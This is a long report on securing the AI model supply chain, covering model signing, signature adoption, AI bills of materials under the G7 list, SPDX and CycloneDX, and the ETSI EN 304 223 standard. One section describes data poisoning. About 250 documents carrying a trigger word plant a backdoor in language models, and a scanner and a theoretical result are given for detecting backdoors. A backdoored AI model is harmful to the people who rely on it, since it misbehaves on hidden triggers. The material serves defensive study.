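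*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded all the settings needed to repeat the compression exactly. In a trial on four of them, the published information was not enough to reproduce any of the main compressed files. Once the researchers had worked out two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit. So outsiders could check compression, unlike training, and the main obstacle is record-keeping. The GGUF format has no field for the missing information.

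### The coalition's paper and its maturity levels

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group that writes guidance on AI security. The governing board approved its paper *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) on 29 September 2025. The paper recommends OMS, and three of the four people who wrote OpenSSF's introduction to that specification also worked on it. This overlap probably helped keep the two texts consistent, but it means the recommendation is not an independent endorsement.

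The paper treats a signature as a way to make a claim. A publisher might claim that these are the files it released, that it trained the model on a certain dataset, or that the model reached a certain score on a test. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it. Users decide whether to believe the claim, and can stop trusting a publisher that turns out to have lied.

The coalition sets out three maturity levels:

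| Level | What the publisher signs | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The model's files | Who published them and whether anyone has changed them |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Links to the models and other components from which this one came | The model's recorded ancestry |
| 3. Structured attestations, model provenance and policy integration | Detailed claims about training, testing and compliance | Whether the claims satisfy the user's own rules, which software can apply automatically |

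The second level records how models are related, whereas an SBOM for AI lists what is in one model. A record of these relationships would have helped in December 2023, when nobody could list the models trained on LAION-5B. But the software is mostly ready only for the first level. When the paper came out, the OMS library could sign files, and its developers planned to add signed provenance later. The paper describes each level in only a few sentences and gives no test for whether a publisher has reached it. A buyer could write "level 1" into a contract with some confidence, but "level 3" could be interpreted in many ways.

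The paper overstates some of the benefits of signing. It says that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails, but cites no law to support this. A signature might well expose publishers to such claims, since it proves who released the faulty model.

### The coalition as a host

CoSAI operates under OASIS Open, a consortium that hosts standards and open-source projects. According to CoSAI, each sponsoring organisation has one vote on the governing board, which approves official documents and controls the budget. A technical steering committee advises the board and has one representative on it. The committee has seats for sponsors and for appointed academic, non-profit and government members.

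Sponsors fund the coalition, and ten of them, including Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA, are "premier" sponsors. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) reports more than 40 industry partners in all. People from Google and Cisco chair the board, and people from IBM and Anthropic chair the steering committee.

CoSAI says anyone can contribute to its technical work without paying, as long as they sign a licence agreement. The work covers software supply chains, preparing defenders, risk governance and the design of AI agents. Unaffiliated researchers can propose changes and even become maintainers, but the sponsors decide what the coalition publishes.

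The role of governments is less clear. OASIS says the coalition brings together experts from industry, government and academia, but all 18 people credited in the signing paper work for companies. Regulators may still have commented on a draft or attended a meeting. None of the 18 works for Hugging Face, although the paper's advice would have the most effect if Hugging Face adopted it.

The paper is not a formal standard. OASIS labels it a "Non-Standards Track Work Product" and says the patent provisions of its intellectual property policy do not apply to it. That seems reasonable for advice, but a company building signing into its products would get no patent assurances from the paper.

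### How many publishers sign and how many users verify

The best census of signing on Hugging Face predates OMS. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, counted signatures on several kinds of software and models in 2023:

| Registry | What it distributes | Signed in 2023 | Valid signatures, as a share of those made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | 97.1% | 72.9% |
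| Docker Hub | Container images | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Models | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Maven Central was the only one of the four registries that required signatures. Docker Hub did not, but its tool handles most of the signing process and will not upload a bad signature. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no sign that well-known attacks or new government and industry standards had led more people to sign, which suggests that publishing a norm may not be enough. The Hugging Face figure counts signatures on individual changes to a repository rather than on whole models, so it is only a rough baseline for OMS.

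Some large publishers have since started signing their models. The coalition's paper reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its own catalogue since March 2025 carries an OMS signature. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all of its Command models on Hugging Face. There seems to be no newer count for the hub as a whole, and signing by two companies is little evidence of how many of the millions of models uploaded by others are signed.

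There is even less evidence on verification. Nguyen and colleagues analyzed 1,156 source files from 817 projects to identify recurring ways that developers load flagged models, and found that none included provenance checks. All of these projects use models with known faults, so their developers may be less careful than most.

The software that companies use to run models in production does not check signatures by default either. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used system for this, and finds that operators must arrange their own verification of downloaded models. Kliukovkin has proposed building it in. If the software hashes a model while it downloads, the check adds less than 0.1% to delivery time, compared with up to 53% for a separate check afterwards. The added time is therefore a poor reason to leave verification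 out, at least if the developers design it well.

### Poisoned models with valid signatures

A poisoned model can carry a valid signature, as in Cesarano and Monperrus's example of the hijacked training cluster. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) illustrates how little an attacker might need to change. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

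Each poisoned document began with text from an ordinary one, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then several hundred randomly chosen pieces of text. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger and to behave normally otherwise. One hundred documents did not reliably do this, but 250 did at every model size tested. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

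An attacker who got such documents into a company's training data would not even need to break into its training cluster.

The experiments have important limits. Gibberish is easy to produce and notice, while a backdoor that writes subtly insecure code or gives a wrong dose may need more examples or may not survive later training. The team did find a similar pattern beyond gibberish, when it poisoned the fine-tuning of existing models to make them obey harmful requests. The researchers also controlled the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get the documents into a company's dataset and past its filters.

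Ordinary file scanners offer little help against this kind of backdoor, because they look for dangerous code or suspicious changes to a model's structure, and the backdoor exists only in the learned weights. Other methods test the model itself, including a scanner that Microsoft researchers published in February 2026. Poisoned models tend to memorise the planted examples, so the scanner gets a model to repeat pieces of its training data, then looks for pieces that behave like triggers. It needs access to the weights and works best when the trigger always produces much the same output.

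Scanning also has a theoretical limit. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no feasible number of queries will reveal. Real attackers may be much less skilled. Still, a clean scan can only make a backdoor less likely, not rule it out.

Liu and Tsai point to earlier work on weights that look harmless at full precision but misbehave once compressed. A hospital could verify the original model's signature, test that model, confirm that the volunteer compressed it honestly, and still end up with a harmful model.

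Signatures are more useful after someone has found a backdoor in a model. A signed record of which models were derived from which could help a hospital learn that its chatbot was derived from the backdoored model.

### Why the default spread further

The evidence suggests that safetensors, the default, spread further than signing, although the two are hard to compare directly. Safetensors came out nearly three years before the signing specification OMS. Besides improving security, it gives publishers and users faster loading, which EleutherAI reports is around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor. Signing doesn't speed anything up, and publishers gain little from it until users verify signatures.

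The history of safetensors suggests that changing defaults works better than offering an option. Most owners ignored optional conversions to the format, while new models largely moved away from pickle as Hugging Face changed its defaults. This is not proof, because owners of old models may have had less reason to care. Maven Central offers similar evidence, since it requires signatures and nearly everyone there signs. But more than a quarter of those signatures were invalid, which suggests that a rule also needs good tools.

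A safer default can also fail. PyTorch made its restricted loader the default, but libraries turned it off when it blocked their models. Safetensors could avoid much of this problem without requiring developers to give anything up, because the hub kept old pickle files available and transformers loaded the safer copy when there was one.

Model signing could follow a similar path for publishers. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs each model automatically when its owner uploads it and then shows visitors that the signature is valid. Google (2025) has said that ideally the training framework would handle both signing and verification, with no extra work for the developer. If an attacker controlled the hub, however, the hub could sign an altered model, and visitors who rely on its label would not notice. Signing at upload would still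 produce far more signatures than asking each publisher to sign.

Verification is harder to turn on by default because most models are unsigned. If loading software refused unsigned models, it would break many working systems, and developers would probably disable the check, as they did with PyTorch's loader. If it accepted them silently, an attacker could delete a model's signature before passing it on. Publishers could instead declare publicly that they sign all their models, and the software would refuse unsigned models only from those publishers. NVIDIA and Cohere could do this today for the models they already sign, but the hubs and loading libraries would have to agree on where to look for the declaration.

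## The G7 list of minimum elements for an AI bill of materials

A signature on a model identifies its publisher but not what went into the model. To find that out, a buyer needs a software bill of materials (SBOM) that covers models and datasets. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a common list of what such a document should contain. The list is voluntary, and a company that adapts another company's model often cannot supply the entries that matter most for security.

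### How the US process defined the SBOM

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, brought industry and government together to define the ordinary SBOM. NTIA's *Multistakeholder Process on Promoting Software Component Transparency* (2018) announced an open meeting in Washington for 19 July 2018. According to *Moving Toward a More Transparent Software Supply Chain* (Friedman, 2019), participants set up four working groups at the meeting. Allan Friedman led the effort at NTIA and later continued it at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

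According to NTIA (2022), participants started with definitions and a modest "baseline" SBOM. People from healthcare and the medical device industry then tested the idea and published their successes and difficulties. The group's motto was "crawl, then walk, then run". In 2021 a presidential order directed NTIA to publish minimum elements for an SBOM, which it did that July. These elements covered data fields, support for automation, and practices such as how often to issue a new SBOM.

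Many of the people who would have to use the list had helped to shape it. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) credit this broad support for much of the list's later influence. They cite a tracker that listed 88 standards and regulations related to SBOMs by June 2026. Friedman led the process he is praising, but the number suggests that a voluntary list can be adopted in binding rules.

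### From a volunteer group to the G7

CISA argued in 2023 that AI is software, so SBOMs should cover AI models and their data. A volunteer group, the SBOM for AI Tiger Team, began work in May 2024, and CISA convened its meetings. *Community-led SBOM project identifying AI use cases enters final stages at CISA* (Livesay, 2025) names Daniel Bardenstein as one of the team's leaders. He also runs Manifest Cyber, which has built a tool for generating SBOMs for AI.

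The volunteers started with the document's uses and left the choice of fields for later. *SBOM for AI Tiger Team Advances AI Transparency* (2025) dates their first public draft to 23 June 2025. The draft covers six uses: complying with regulations, handling vulnerabilities and incidents, protecting intellectual property, managing supplier risks, assessing open-source models, and tracking models over their lifetime.

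The G7's cybersecurity working group published a "shared vision" of an SBOM for AI in the same month, which explained the purpose of the document and sketched broad groups of information, called clusters. Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) then led the work of filling them in. Government experts met online and in person between August 2025 and February 2026 and decided by consensus. They changed some of the original clusters, added others and dropped a few.

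The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* in May 2026. Agencies from all seven countries signed it, and the European Commission collaborated on it.

### The seven clusters

| Cluster | Number of elements | What the elements describe |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The document itself: who wrote it, when, with which tool and in which format |
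| System | 9 | The AI system as a whole: its parts, its producer, its purpose and how data move through it |
| Models | 13 | Each model: name, version, hash, licence, ancestry, known limits and training method |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset: origin, content, sensitivity, licence and hash |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of its hardware |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, the producer's security policy and known vulnerabilities |
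| Performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, and operating figures such as uptime |

The list has 50 elements, although Friedman and Leiserson count 48. These elements supplement those of an ordinary SBOM, which an AI system still needs for its libraries and other software.

The list defines some elements much more precisely than others. The model's hash, for example, must come with the name of the algorithm that produced it, taken from an official register, so that a buyer's software can repeat the calculation. By contrast, "security controls" may include encryption, filters for harmful prompts or locks on server rooms. The supplier may describe the training method by linking to a document, which a person can read but a program cannot easily compare with another supplier's.

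### An example for a fine-tuned model

Suppose the software firm that built the invented hospital's chatbot fills in part of the list. The firm calls its model MediReply 1.0 and made it by fine-tuning a volunteer's compressed copy of OpenBase-8B, an open-weight model that is also invented.

| Element | Entry | Who can complete it | Trade secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBOM author | The software firm | The firm | No |
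| System data flow | Patient's question, filter, model, filter, reply; connection to patient records | The firm | Perhaps in the details |
| Model name and version | MediReply 1.0 | The firm | No |
| Model hash value | Fingerprint of the finished weights file | The firm | No |
| Model description (ancestry) | Fine-tuned from a compressed copy of OpenBase-8B | The firm for its own step; the volunteer and original developer for the rest | Sometimes |
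| Model training properties | Supervised fine-tuning; link to a paper on the original training | The firm and the original developer | Often |
| Provenance of fine-tuning data | 2,000 answers by pharmacists, based on a licensed drug database | The firm | Probably, and the licence may forbid disclosure |
| Provenance of original training data | Withheld by the developer | The original developer | Usually |
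| Hash of original training data | Unknown | The original developer | Probably not |
| Infrastructure hardware | No list available | The cloud provider | Perhaps |
| Security controls | Input and output filters; staff access limits | The firm | Perhaps, since details could help attackers |
| Security metrics | Filters blocked 940 of 1,000 test attacks | The firm | No |

The firm can complete seven of these twelve rows alone. It needs the volunteer or the original developer to finish two more, and it cannot complete the last three. Those three include both rows about the original training data, where an attacker may have planted a backdoor that survives fine-tuning.

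Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and the ancestry of their models as trade secrets, so this information will be missing for the most widely used models. They would keep the fields for it anyway and have suppliers mark each gap as a "known unknown". They hope that visible gaps, together with pressure from buyers, will gradually make disclosure more normal.

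A supplier can also give useful information without revealing the data. A hash of a dataset does not expose its contents, but the developer can use it later to show whether they used a file that turned out to be poisoned. This works only for an exact copy, and hashes are awkward for very large or constantly changing collections. A buyer might instead ask for a certificate on one point. In Friedman and Leiserson's example, a European company wants proof that a supplier's training data came from places with data protection rules, without asking for the full list of sources.

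### A minimum that nobody has to meet

The G7 text recommends that an SBOM for AI include all the minimum elements, but it also calls them "not mandatory". It creates no standard, requirement or law, and leaves the details of implementation to others. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a statement by ANSSI, the French agency that co-published the text, nevertheless congratulates Italy and Germany on the "minimum requirements".

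Friedman thinks the title is wrong. He told the news site CyberScoop that "these aren't the minimum elements", since the text lists information that could be useful and does not set minimum requirements. CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI 'ingredients list'* also quotes two people who have built tools for generating SBOMs for AI. Dmitry Raidman of the company Cybeats said the list covers 80 to 90% of what is needed and finally provides a baseline, but deals poorly with what happens while a system is running. Bardenstein also welcomed the list, but worried about how easily organisations could put it into practice.

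The disagreement matters most in contracts. A hospital that follows the joint guidance of March 2026 and requires an AI bill of materials can now name the G7 list in its contract, but a supplier could leave 30 of the 50 elements blank and reasonably argue that it has complied. The hospital would have to specify which elements it requires, and another hospital might choose different ones.

Friedman and Leiserson also object that the drafters did not base the list on input from the people who would use it. The G7 text credits only experts within the working group. Some ideas may have reached the drafters informally, since CISA convened the volunteers and co-published the text. The memo proposes a new public process, starting from 21 fields about models and datasets plus a full SBOM. In the meantime, contracts could require suppliers to keep records of their components and answer questions about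 them. This would be easier to introduce, but buyers would have to trust that the records exist.

The working group also considered an element for the degree to which a system makes decisions on its own. It recognised that this could help users judge how much damage a compromise might do, but decided against a separate element, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. Leaving it out seems acceptable for a chatbot that only answers questions, but less so for an agent that can change a prescription. The data flow element would show that such an agent is connected to the pharmacy's system, but not whether a person must approve each change.

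### The general SBOM list of July 2026

Two months after the G7 list, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaced NTIA's 2021 list for software in general. It has 17 data fields, ten of them new, including each component's hash and licence. Under the 2021 version, an SBOM had to list only the components that a product uses directly, because the tools of the time could do little more. It must now list every component, including those that others bring in. A company that had LiteLLM only because another package depended on it would therefore find it in the SBOM.

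Eighteen organisations from 14 countries signed the July text, compared with seven national agencies for the G7 list. The additional countries are Australia, Czechia, India, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Poland, Slovakia and South Korea. The United Kingdom signed the G7 list but not the July text, which does not explain why. CISA had published a draft in August 2025 and revised it in response to public comments. The G7 text does not mention a similar step.

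The July text applies to AI software but adds no elements for it, and refers readers to the G7 list. A buyer of an AI system should probably ask for the elements in both, because the July text allows authors to leave out files that are not code. A supplier could use this to omit a dataset or even the model weights.

The text from CISA and its partners is also stricter about missing items. Under the G7 text, authors should mark some of these, such as a version or a hash, as unknown. CISA and its partners want authors to say whether each missing item is unknown or deliberately withheld, and to give recipients a way to ask about withheld security information. If the original developer of OpenBase-8B followed this rule, it could still keep its data sources secret, but it would have to say that it was withholding them. Under the same text, a recipient may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author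 withholds essential information.

### How SPDX and CycloneDX carry the information

The G7 list sets out what to record, and two open formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, set out where each item goes in a file so that software can read it. The Linux Foundation hosts SPDX, and an earlier version of it is an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, created CycloneDX, which the standards body Ecma International has adopted. Organisations often prefer SPDX for tracking licences and origins and CycloneDX for tracking vulnerabilities, but either format can do both. CISA advises buyers to accept any widely used format that works with the others.

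An SPDX file describes each component separately and records how the components are related. Version 3.0 added two profiles, or sets of fields, one for AI models and one for datasets. For MediReply, the model's entry would list its type, its settings and its known limitations. The entry for the pharmacists' answers would record how the firm collected them and whether they contain sensitive personal information. A link between the two entries would show that the firm trained the model on those answers.

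CycloneDX records the model as a component in a JSON file, along with its licences, documentation and external links. Some of this information comes from the model card, a description that the developer publishes with the model. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) compares a model card to a nutrition label and a bill of materials to an ingredients list. The card mainly describes the model's performance and purpose, while the bill of materials lists its parts and where they came from.

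Users can also add their own fields. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends CycloneDX for secure centres where researchers analyse sensitive data. One of the added fields records the method used to keep personal details out of published results. Such fields meet a local need, but another organisation's software may not be able to interpret them, which is one reason for an agreed list.

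A community wrote the AI parts of SPDX well before the G7 text. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes the process from the inside. A working group formed in 2021 and met online for an hour a week, and anyone could join. By May 2024 it had held 82 meetings with 92 participants, only 20 of whom had attended more than six times. People joined and left as their employers' priorities changed, sometimes leaving important work unfinished, so the group gave a rotating core of members the authority to make decisions.

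The group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. It kept a field only if it served the purpose of the document, there was a workable way to record it, and there was consensus that it was necessary. Early drafts were meant to cover nearly everything, and practitioners objected because most organisations do not keep such detailed records. The final version requires only five fields for a model and six for a dataset. For example, it has one field for biases the developer already knows about, rather than a list of every possible kind of bias.

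Outsiders also changed the design. An audience question at a conference led the group to replace free text about energy use with structured entries that software can search. After feedback in Japan, it merged separate fields for the history of models and data because keeping both would have been too much work. A public consultation that began in May 2023 brought in 20 formal proposals about the AI parts, and the group accepted 16. SPDX 3.0 came out in April 2024.

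The comparison supports Friedman's complaint about the G7 list. The SPDX group spent years asking practitioners what they could supply and ended up with 11 required fields, while the G7's government experts worked for seven months and produced 50 elements, none of them required. But the SPDX group finished its main work before AI agents became common. In version 3.1, it plans to add fields for agents' identity and capabilities, which could record some of the information about autonomy that the G7 left out.

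Rajbahadur and colleagues tested whether the format could represent the information that users need. It could represent all 46 requirements that they drew from eight studies, and 13 of the 14 items that they examined in the EU AI Act. The first of these tests gives little evidence about whether anybody has the information. In a more informative trial at a large software company, automatic searches of public sources could fill only 40% of the fields for models from other organisations.

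### How complete and accurate real documents are

Most models on Hugging Face do not come with a bill of materials, but software can build one from what the publisher has posted. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) did this for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, using an OWASP tool that writes CycloneDX files and scores each one out of 100. The average score was 54, and no file scored above 69.

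Even 54 is generous. The tool gives up to 20 points for basic items such as the document's serial number, which every file had. The section based on model cards, which carries most of the information peculiar to AI, was on average only 20% complete. A few of the individual fields show the problem:

| Information | Share of documents that included it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Any dataset | 39% |
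| Hyperparameters (settings that control training) | 25% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |
| Degree of autonomy | 0% |

If the G7 had included autonomy, publishers might well have left that field empty too.

The tool may be partly responsible for the low scores. Almost every document got exactly 40% for its metadata, which would be strange if the score depended mainly on what thousands of different publishers had written. The tool also uses OWASP's list of fields, which differs from the G7's. Publishers may know more than they post, so a supplier that prepared its own document could score higher. The study therefore measures how much a buyer can learn automatically from a public page, which is the only source for many open models.

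A complete document may still be wrong. Radanliev and colleagues report that SBOM generators often produce different results from the same software because they use different rules to identify dependencies. Nobody seems to have measured on a comparable scale how often the entries in an SBOM for AI are true. An attacker could also falsify the document, for example by leaving out a malicious component. A signature would reveal changes made after the author finished, but not an omission by the author.

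AI coding tools add another source of error. Trent (2026), in *SBOMs Under Pressure*, argues that these tools bring in code that never appears in a traditional SBOM. If an assistant copies a flawed function into a program, an SBOM generator that looks for named packages will probably miss it. CISA advises listing borrowed code as if it were a separate component, but developers cannot do this if they don't know the assistant copied it.

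### Whether a bill of materials helps against attacks

Supporters of an SBOM for AI admit that a list of components does not stop an attacker. Friedman and Leiserson write that the data in an SBOM for AI do not by themselves significantly improve a customer's security. The G7 text likewise calls the SBOM insufficient on its own and says users must connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and to security advisories. An SBOM also describes a system at one moment, whereas an AI agent may pick up new tools and data while it runs.

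In the LiteLLM compromise of March 2026, for example, an SBOM would have listed version 1.82.7 as an ordinary component while people were downloading it, because no database yet described it as malicious. The SBOM might also have omitted the compromised scanner that gave the attackers access, since the scanner was a tool in the build pipeline and not part of the finished product.

Supporters reply that an SBOM speeds up the response. Once the warning came, a company with up-to-date SBOMs could search all its software for two version numbers instead of asking each team what it had installed. NTIA says that after the discovery of a severe flaw in Log4j, a small Java program that thousands of applications contained, companies with SBOMs quickly found out whether they had it and where. CISA and ANSSI also say that SBOMs shorten response times, and Ngo, of Microsoft, names incident response as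 one of the two most routine uses of an SBOM for AI.

The argument is plausible, but none of them reports how much time companies saved, and NTIA had been promoting SBOMs for more than three years when it reported the Log4j case. Rajbahadur and colleagues cite earlier research that found faster repairs, but add that the benefit depends heavily on good data and tools. The benefit also depends on what the customer buys. Meta bought training data and services from Mercor, so it may have had no SBOM to search for LiteLLM. According to CISA's text, SBOMs for cloud services still need work, partly because such services change so often.

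For models, a search works only if somebody has recorded the right links. A hospital that has its model's exact identifier can check it against the databases that flag dangerous models. If the fault lies in a dataset, as it did with LAION-5B, the hospital needs to know which datasets went into the model and into every model it was derived from. Only 39% of the documents that Erfan and colleagues generated named any dataset, so today such a search would probably miss many of the affected models.

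## From a UK code of practice to an ETSI standard

A hospital that wants its supplier to record where a model's training data came from can write that requirement into the contract or cite a standard that already contains it. One such standard is EN 304 223, which ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, adopted on 8 December 2025. It began as international guidelines. The British government turned them into a voluntary code, which it then took to ETSI.

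| Date | Text | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Guidelines for secure AI system development | Cyber agencies from 18 countries |
| May 2024 | Draft code, with 12 principles | UK government, for public comment |
| 31 January 2025 | AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, with 13 principles | UK government |
| April 2025 | Technical specification TS 104 223 | An ETSI technical committee |
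| 8 December 2025 | European standard EN 304 223 | National standards organisations |

### The 2023 guidelines and the draft code

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA led the work on the guidelines, with help from experts at Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies. SC Media's *4 key takeaways from new global AI security guidelines* quotes the central idea about supply chains, that providers "should take responsibility for the security outcomes of users" further down the chain, because users often cannot see or judge the risks in the components they buy. The agencies also advised developers to apply their own security standards to suppliers, and to be ready to replace a critical component that did not meet them.

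Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology turned this advice into a draft code. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* set out the draft and the evidence for it. In a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it, 47% had no security practices specific to AI. When asked about AI companies, 39% did not expect them to build in particular security features, and 33% were unsure. These answers support the case for a common list of requirements. There was less evidence of actual harm. A risk assessment for the department identified 22 examples of attacks on AI, but only a few had happened outside research.

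### What the consultation changed

The consultation ran for 12 weeks and drew 123 responses. According to the UK government's *response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), 80% of those who answered the question supported the plan to write a code and then turn it into a global standard, and 11% opposed it. Of the 72 respondents who said where their organisation was headquartered, 54% were in Britain and 7% elsewhere in Europe. At least 83% of respondents supported each principle, and the supply chain principle had the lowest support.

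The final wording appears in the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, although the whole code is voluntary. These are the main changes that affect the supply chain:

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Code, January 2025 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Developers and system operators "shall require suppliers to adhere to the same security expectations" as for other software | They "shall follow secure software supply chain processes" | Consistency with other frameworks |
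| Poorly documented components | Developers shall be able to justify using them | System operators shall justify them in writing and share this with users | Simplicity, but no reason for moving the duty |
| Public training data | Developers and data controllers shall validate that it will not compromise security | Developers shall document where it came from and how they use it | Poisoning usually comes to light after training, if at all |
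| Hashes (file fingerprints) | Developers should include hashes or signatures in their documentation | Developers shall release hashes for model components | Respondents' feedback |
| Replacement of critical components | Developers and system operators should be prepared to switch | No equivalent | None |
| Models that others have released | No equivalent | Developers and system operators shall re-run evaluations before use | Respondents' feedback |

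Sixty-two respondents commented on the supply chain principle. Some found it too burdensome, while others wanted to add to it. The government summarised the comments by theme without naming respondents, so readers cannot tell whether AI companies asked for the weaker clause on suppliers.

The change on training data was probably wise. If 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, no developer can guarantee that text from the open web is safe. A developer that has recorded each page's address and collection time, as the code recommends, can at least check later whether it used a page that turned out to be poisoned.

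The change on suppliers is harder to defend. The draft would have made each buyer pass the code's requirements on to its suppliers, which is how a voluntary norm can reach companies that never signed up to it. Under the final code, an organisation "shall" investigate an outside provider it works with but only "should" ensure that the provider follows the code.

The rule on hashes became stricter, but it no longer includes signatures. A hash alone gives weaker protection, because an attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and the hash.

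Respondents repeatedly asked for more detail. Of those who answered, 45% thought the draft had enough detail to improve security, and 32% thought it did not. The UK government called the 45% a majority, although it was less than half, and cited this support when it declined to add more detailed provisions. Instead, it commissioned a separate implementation guide from the technology company Kainos.

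The cost of following the code also remained unclear. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about it, 62% expected some financial or other impact, but very few supplied figures. The government replied that successful attacks would cost more than good security, but gave no estimate of either. Some respondents wanted the requirements made mandatory at once, but the government chose to pursue the standard first.

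### Who has to do what

The final text of the standard is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It has 72 provisions under 13 principles, and 49 of them contain at least one "shall". All six provisions on the supply chain do. The standard divides most of the work among three roles:

| Role | Examples of what it "shall" do | Examples of what it "should" do |
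|---|---|---|
| Developer: creates or adapts a model or system | Release hashes; document the origin of public training data; provide security updates where possible | Give its documentation and test results to system operators |
| System operator: deploys or maintains a system | Justify poorly documented components; test before deployment; tell users before updating a model | Check logs for signs of poisoning; be able to restore a known good state |
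| Data custodian: controls permissions for data and their integrity | Keep an inventory of its assets; check and clean data; make sure the system's use suits the data's sensitivity | Nothing specific to this role |

The consultation shaped these roles too. Respondents objected to the draft's use of "data controller", which has a different meaning in data protection law. The government also widened the definition of "developer" to include anyone who adapts a model, because several parties often work on an open-source model.

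One organisation can hold several roles. In the hospital chatbot example, the hospital is a system operator. The software firm is a developer because it fine-tuned the model, and it is also a system operator if it deploys the chatbot under contract. The volunteer who compressed the model is also a developer, since the definition includes individuals. Read literally, the standard would require this volunteer to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and test an incident plan. ETSI acknowledges that some provisions suit open-source models less well and refers readers to a separate guide, TR 104 128.

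The division leaves the hospital in a weak position. It must ("shall") justify using a poorly documented model, but the company that trained the model is only advised ("should") to hand over the documentation. The UK government chose "should" because some developers might find sharing complicated. The hospital can comply by recording that no other supplier was available, assessing the risk, adding safeguards and telling its users. These steps are useful, but they put much of the work on the party that knows least about the model, which the 2023 guidelines were meant to avoid.

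Some important parties may fall outside the roles. LiteLLM's maintainers produce a library, which is neither a model nor clearly an AI system, so they may not count as developers. A model hub that only distributes other people's files does not fit any role well. The UK government wrote that vendors who offer models or components without developing or deploying them were unlikely to be in the code's scope. It referred them to its codes for software and governance instead. The ETSI standard omits this explanation.

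The standard also does not define "secure software supply chain processes". The 2023 guidelines at least pointed to SLSA, the graded scheme for protecting software builds. The eight agencies asked for a software bill of materials in their March 2026 guidance, but ETSI only lists CISA's page on the subject as further reading. A buyer who wants SLSA or a bill of materials must still specify it in the contract.

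### How ETSI reaches agreement

The UK government chose ETSI because industry has a large role there, its standards are free to read and its process is usually fast. Some respondents would have preferred work in other standards bodies, or no new standard.

Companies, universities, associations and public bodies can join ETSI. Those based in the European postal and telecommunications area, which extends beyond the EU, become full members, and those from elsewhere become associates. Both can work in technical groups and vote. Observers cannot take part in the groups or see drafts. ETSI's *Contribution classes* gives the annual fees:

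| Member | Annual fee | Voting weight |
|---|---|---|
| University or public research body | €2,100 | 3 |
| Company with fewer than ten staff | €3,150 | 3 |
| Other small or medium-sized company, or an association | €6,300 | 3 |
| Company with over €8 billion in revenue from information and communications technology | €162,450 | 29 |

The university pays €700 per unit of voting weight, while the largest company pays about €5,600. The company still has almost ten times the university's voting weight, and it can more easily spare staff to write drafts. An unpaid maintainer without an organisation has no obvious way to join, but may be able to comment when a national body consults the public.

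ETSI's *Standards making process* and ETSI's *NSOs Guide* (2023) describe how a text of this kind becomes a European standard:

1. At least four members propose the work, and the relevant group agrees to take it on.
2. A technical committee of members' representatives writes the draft and seeks consensus. For a technical specification, the committee's approval is enough.
3. For a European standard, national standards organisations receive the draft. They have 90 days to consult people in their countries and cast one vote per country.
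4. The draft passes if at least 71% of the weighted votes cast are in favour. Countries that hold 30% of the weight can therefore block it.
5. The committee considers any technical comments. If it makes minor changes, the countries vote again over 60 days.
6. The national organisations publish the standard in their own countries and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it.

The committee's specification, TS 104 223, came out in April 2025, less than three months after the British code. The national consultation and vote on the European standard ran from 8 September to 8 December. ETSI adopted the standard the day voting closed, leaving no time for a second vote, so the consultation apparently led to no technical changes. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish the standard and withdraw conflicting ones.

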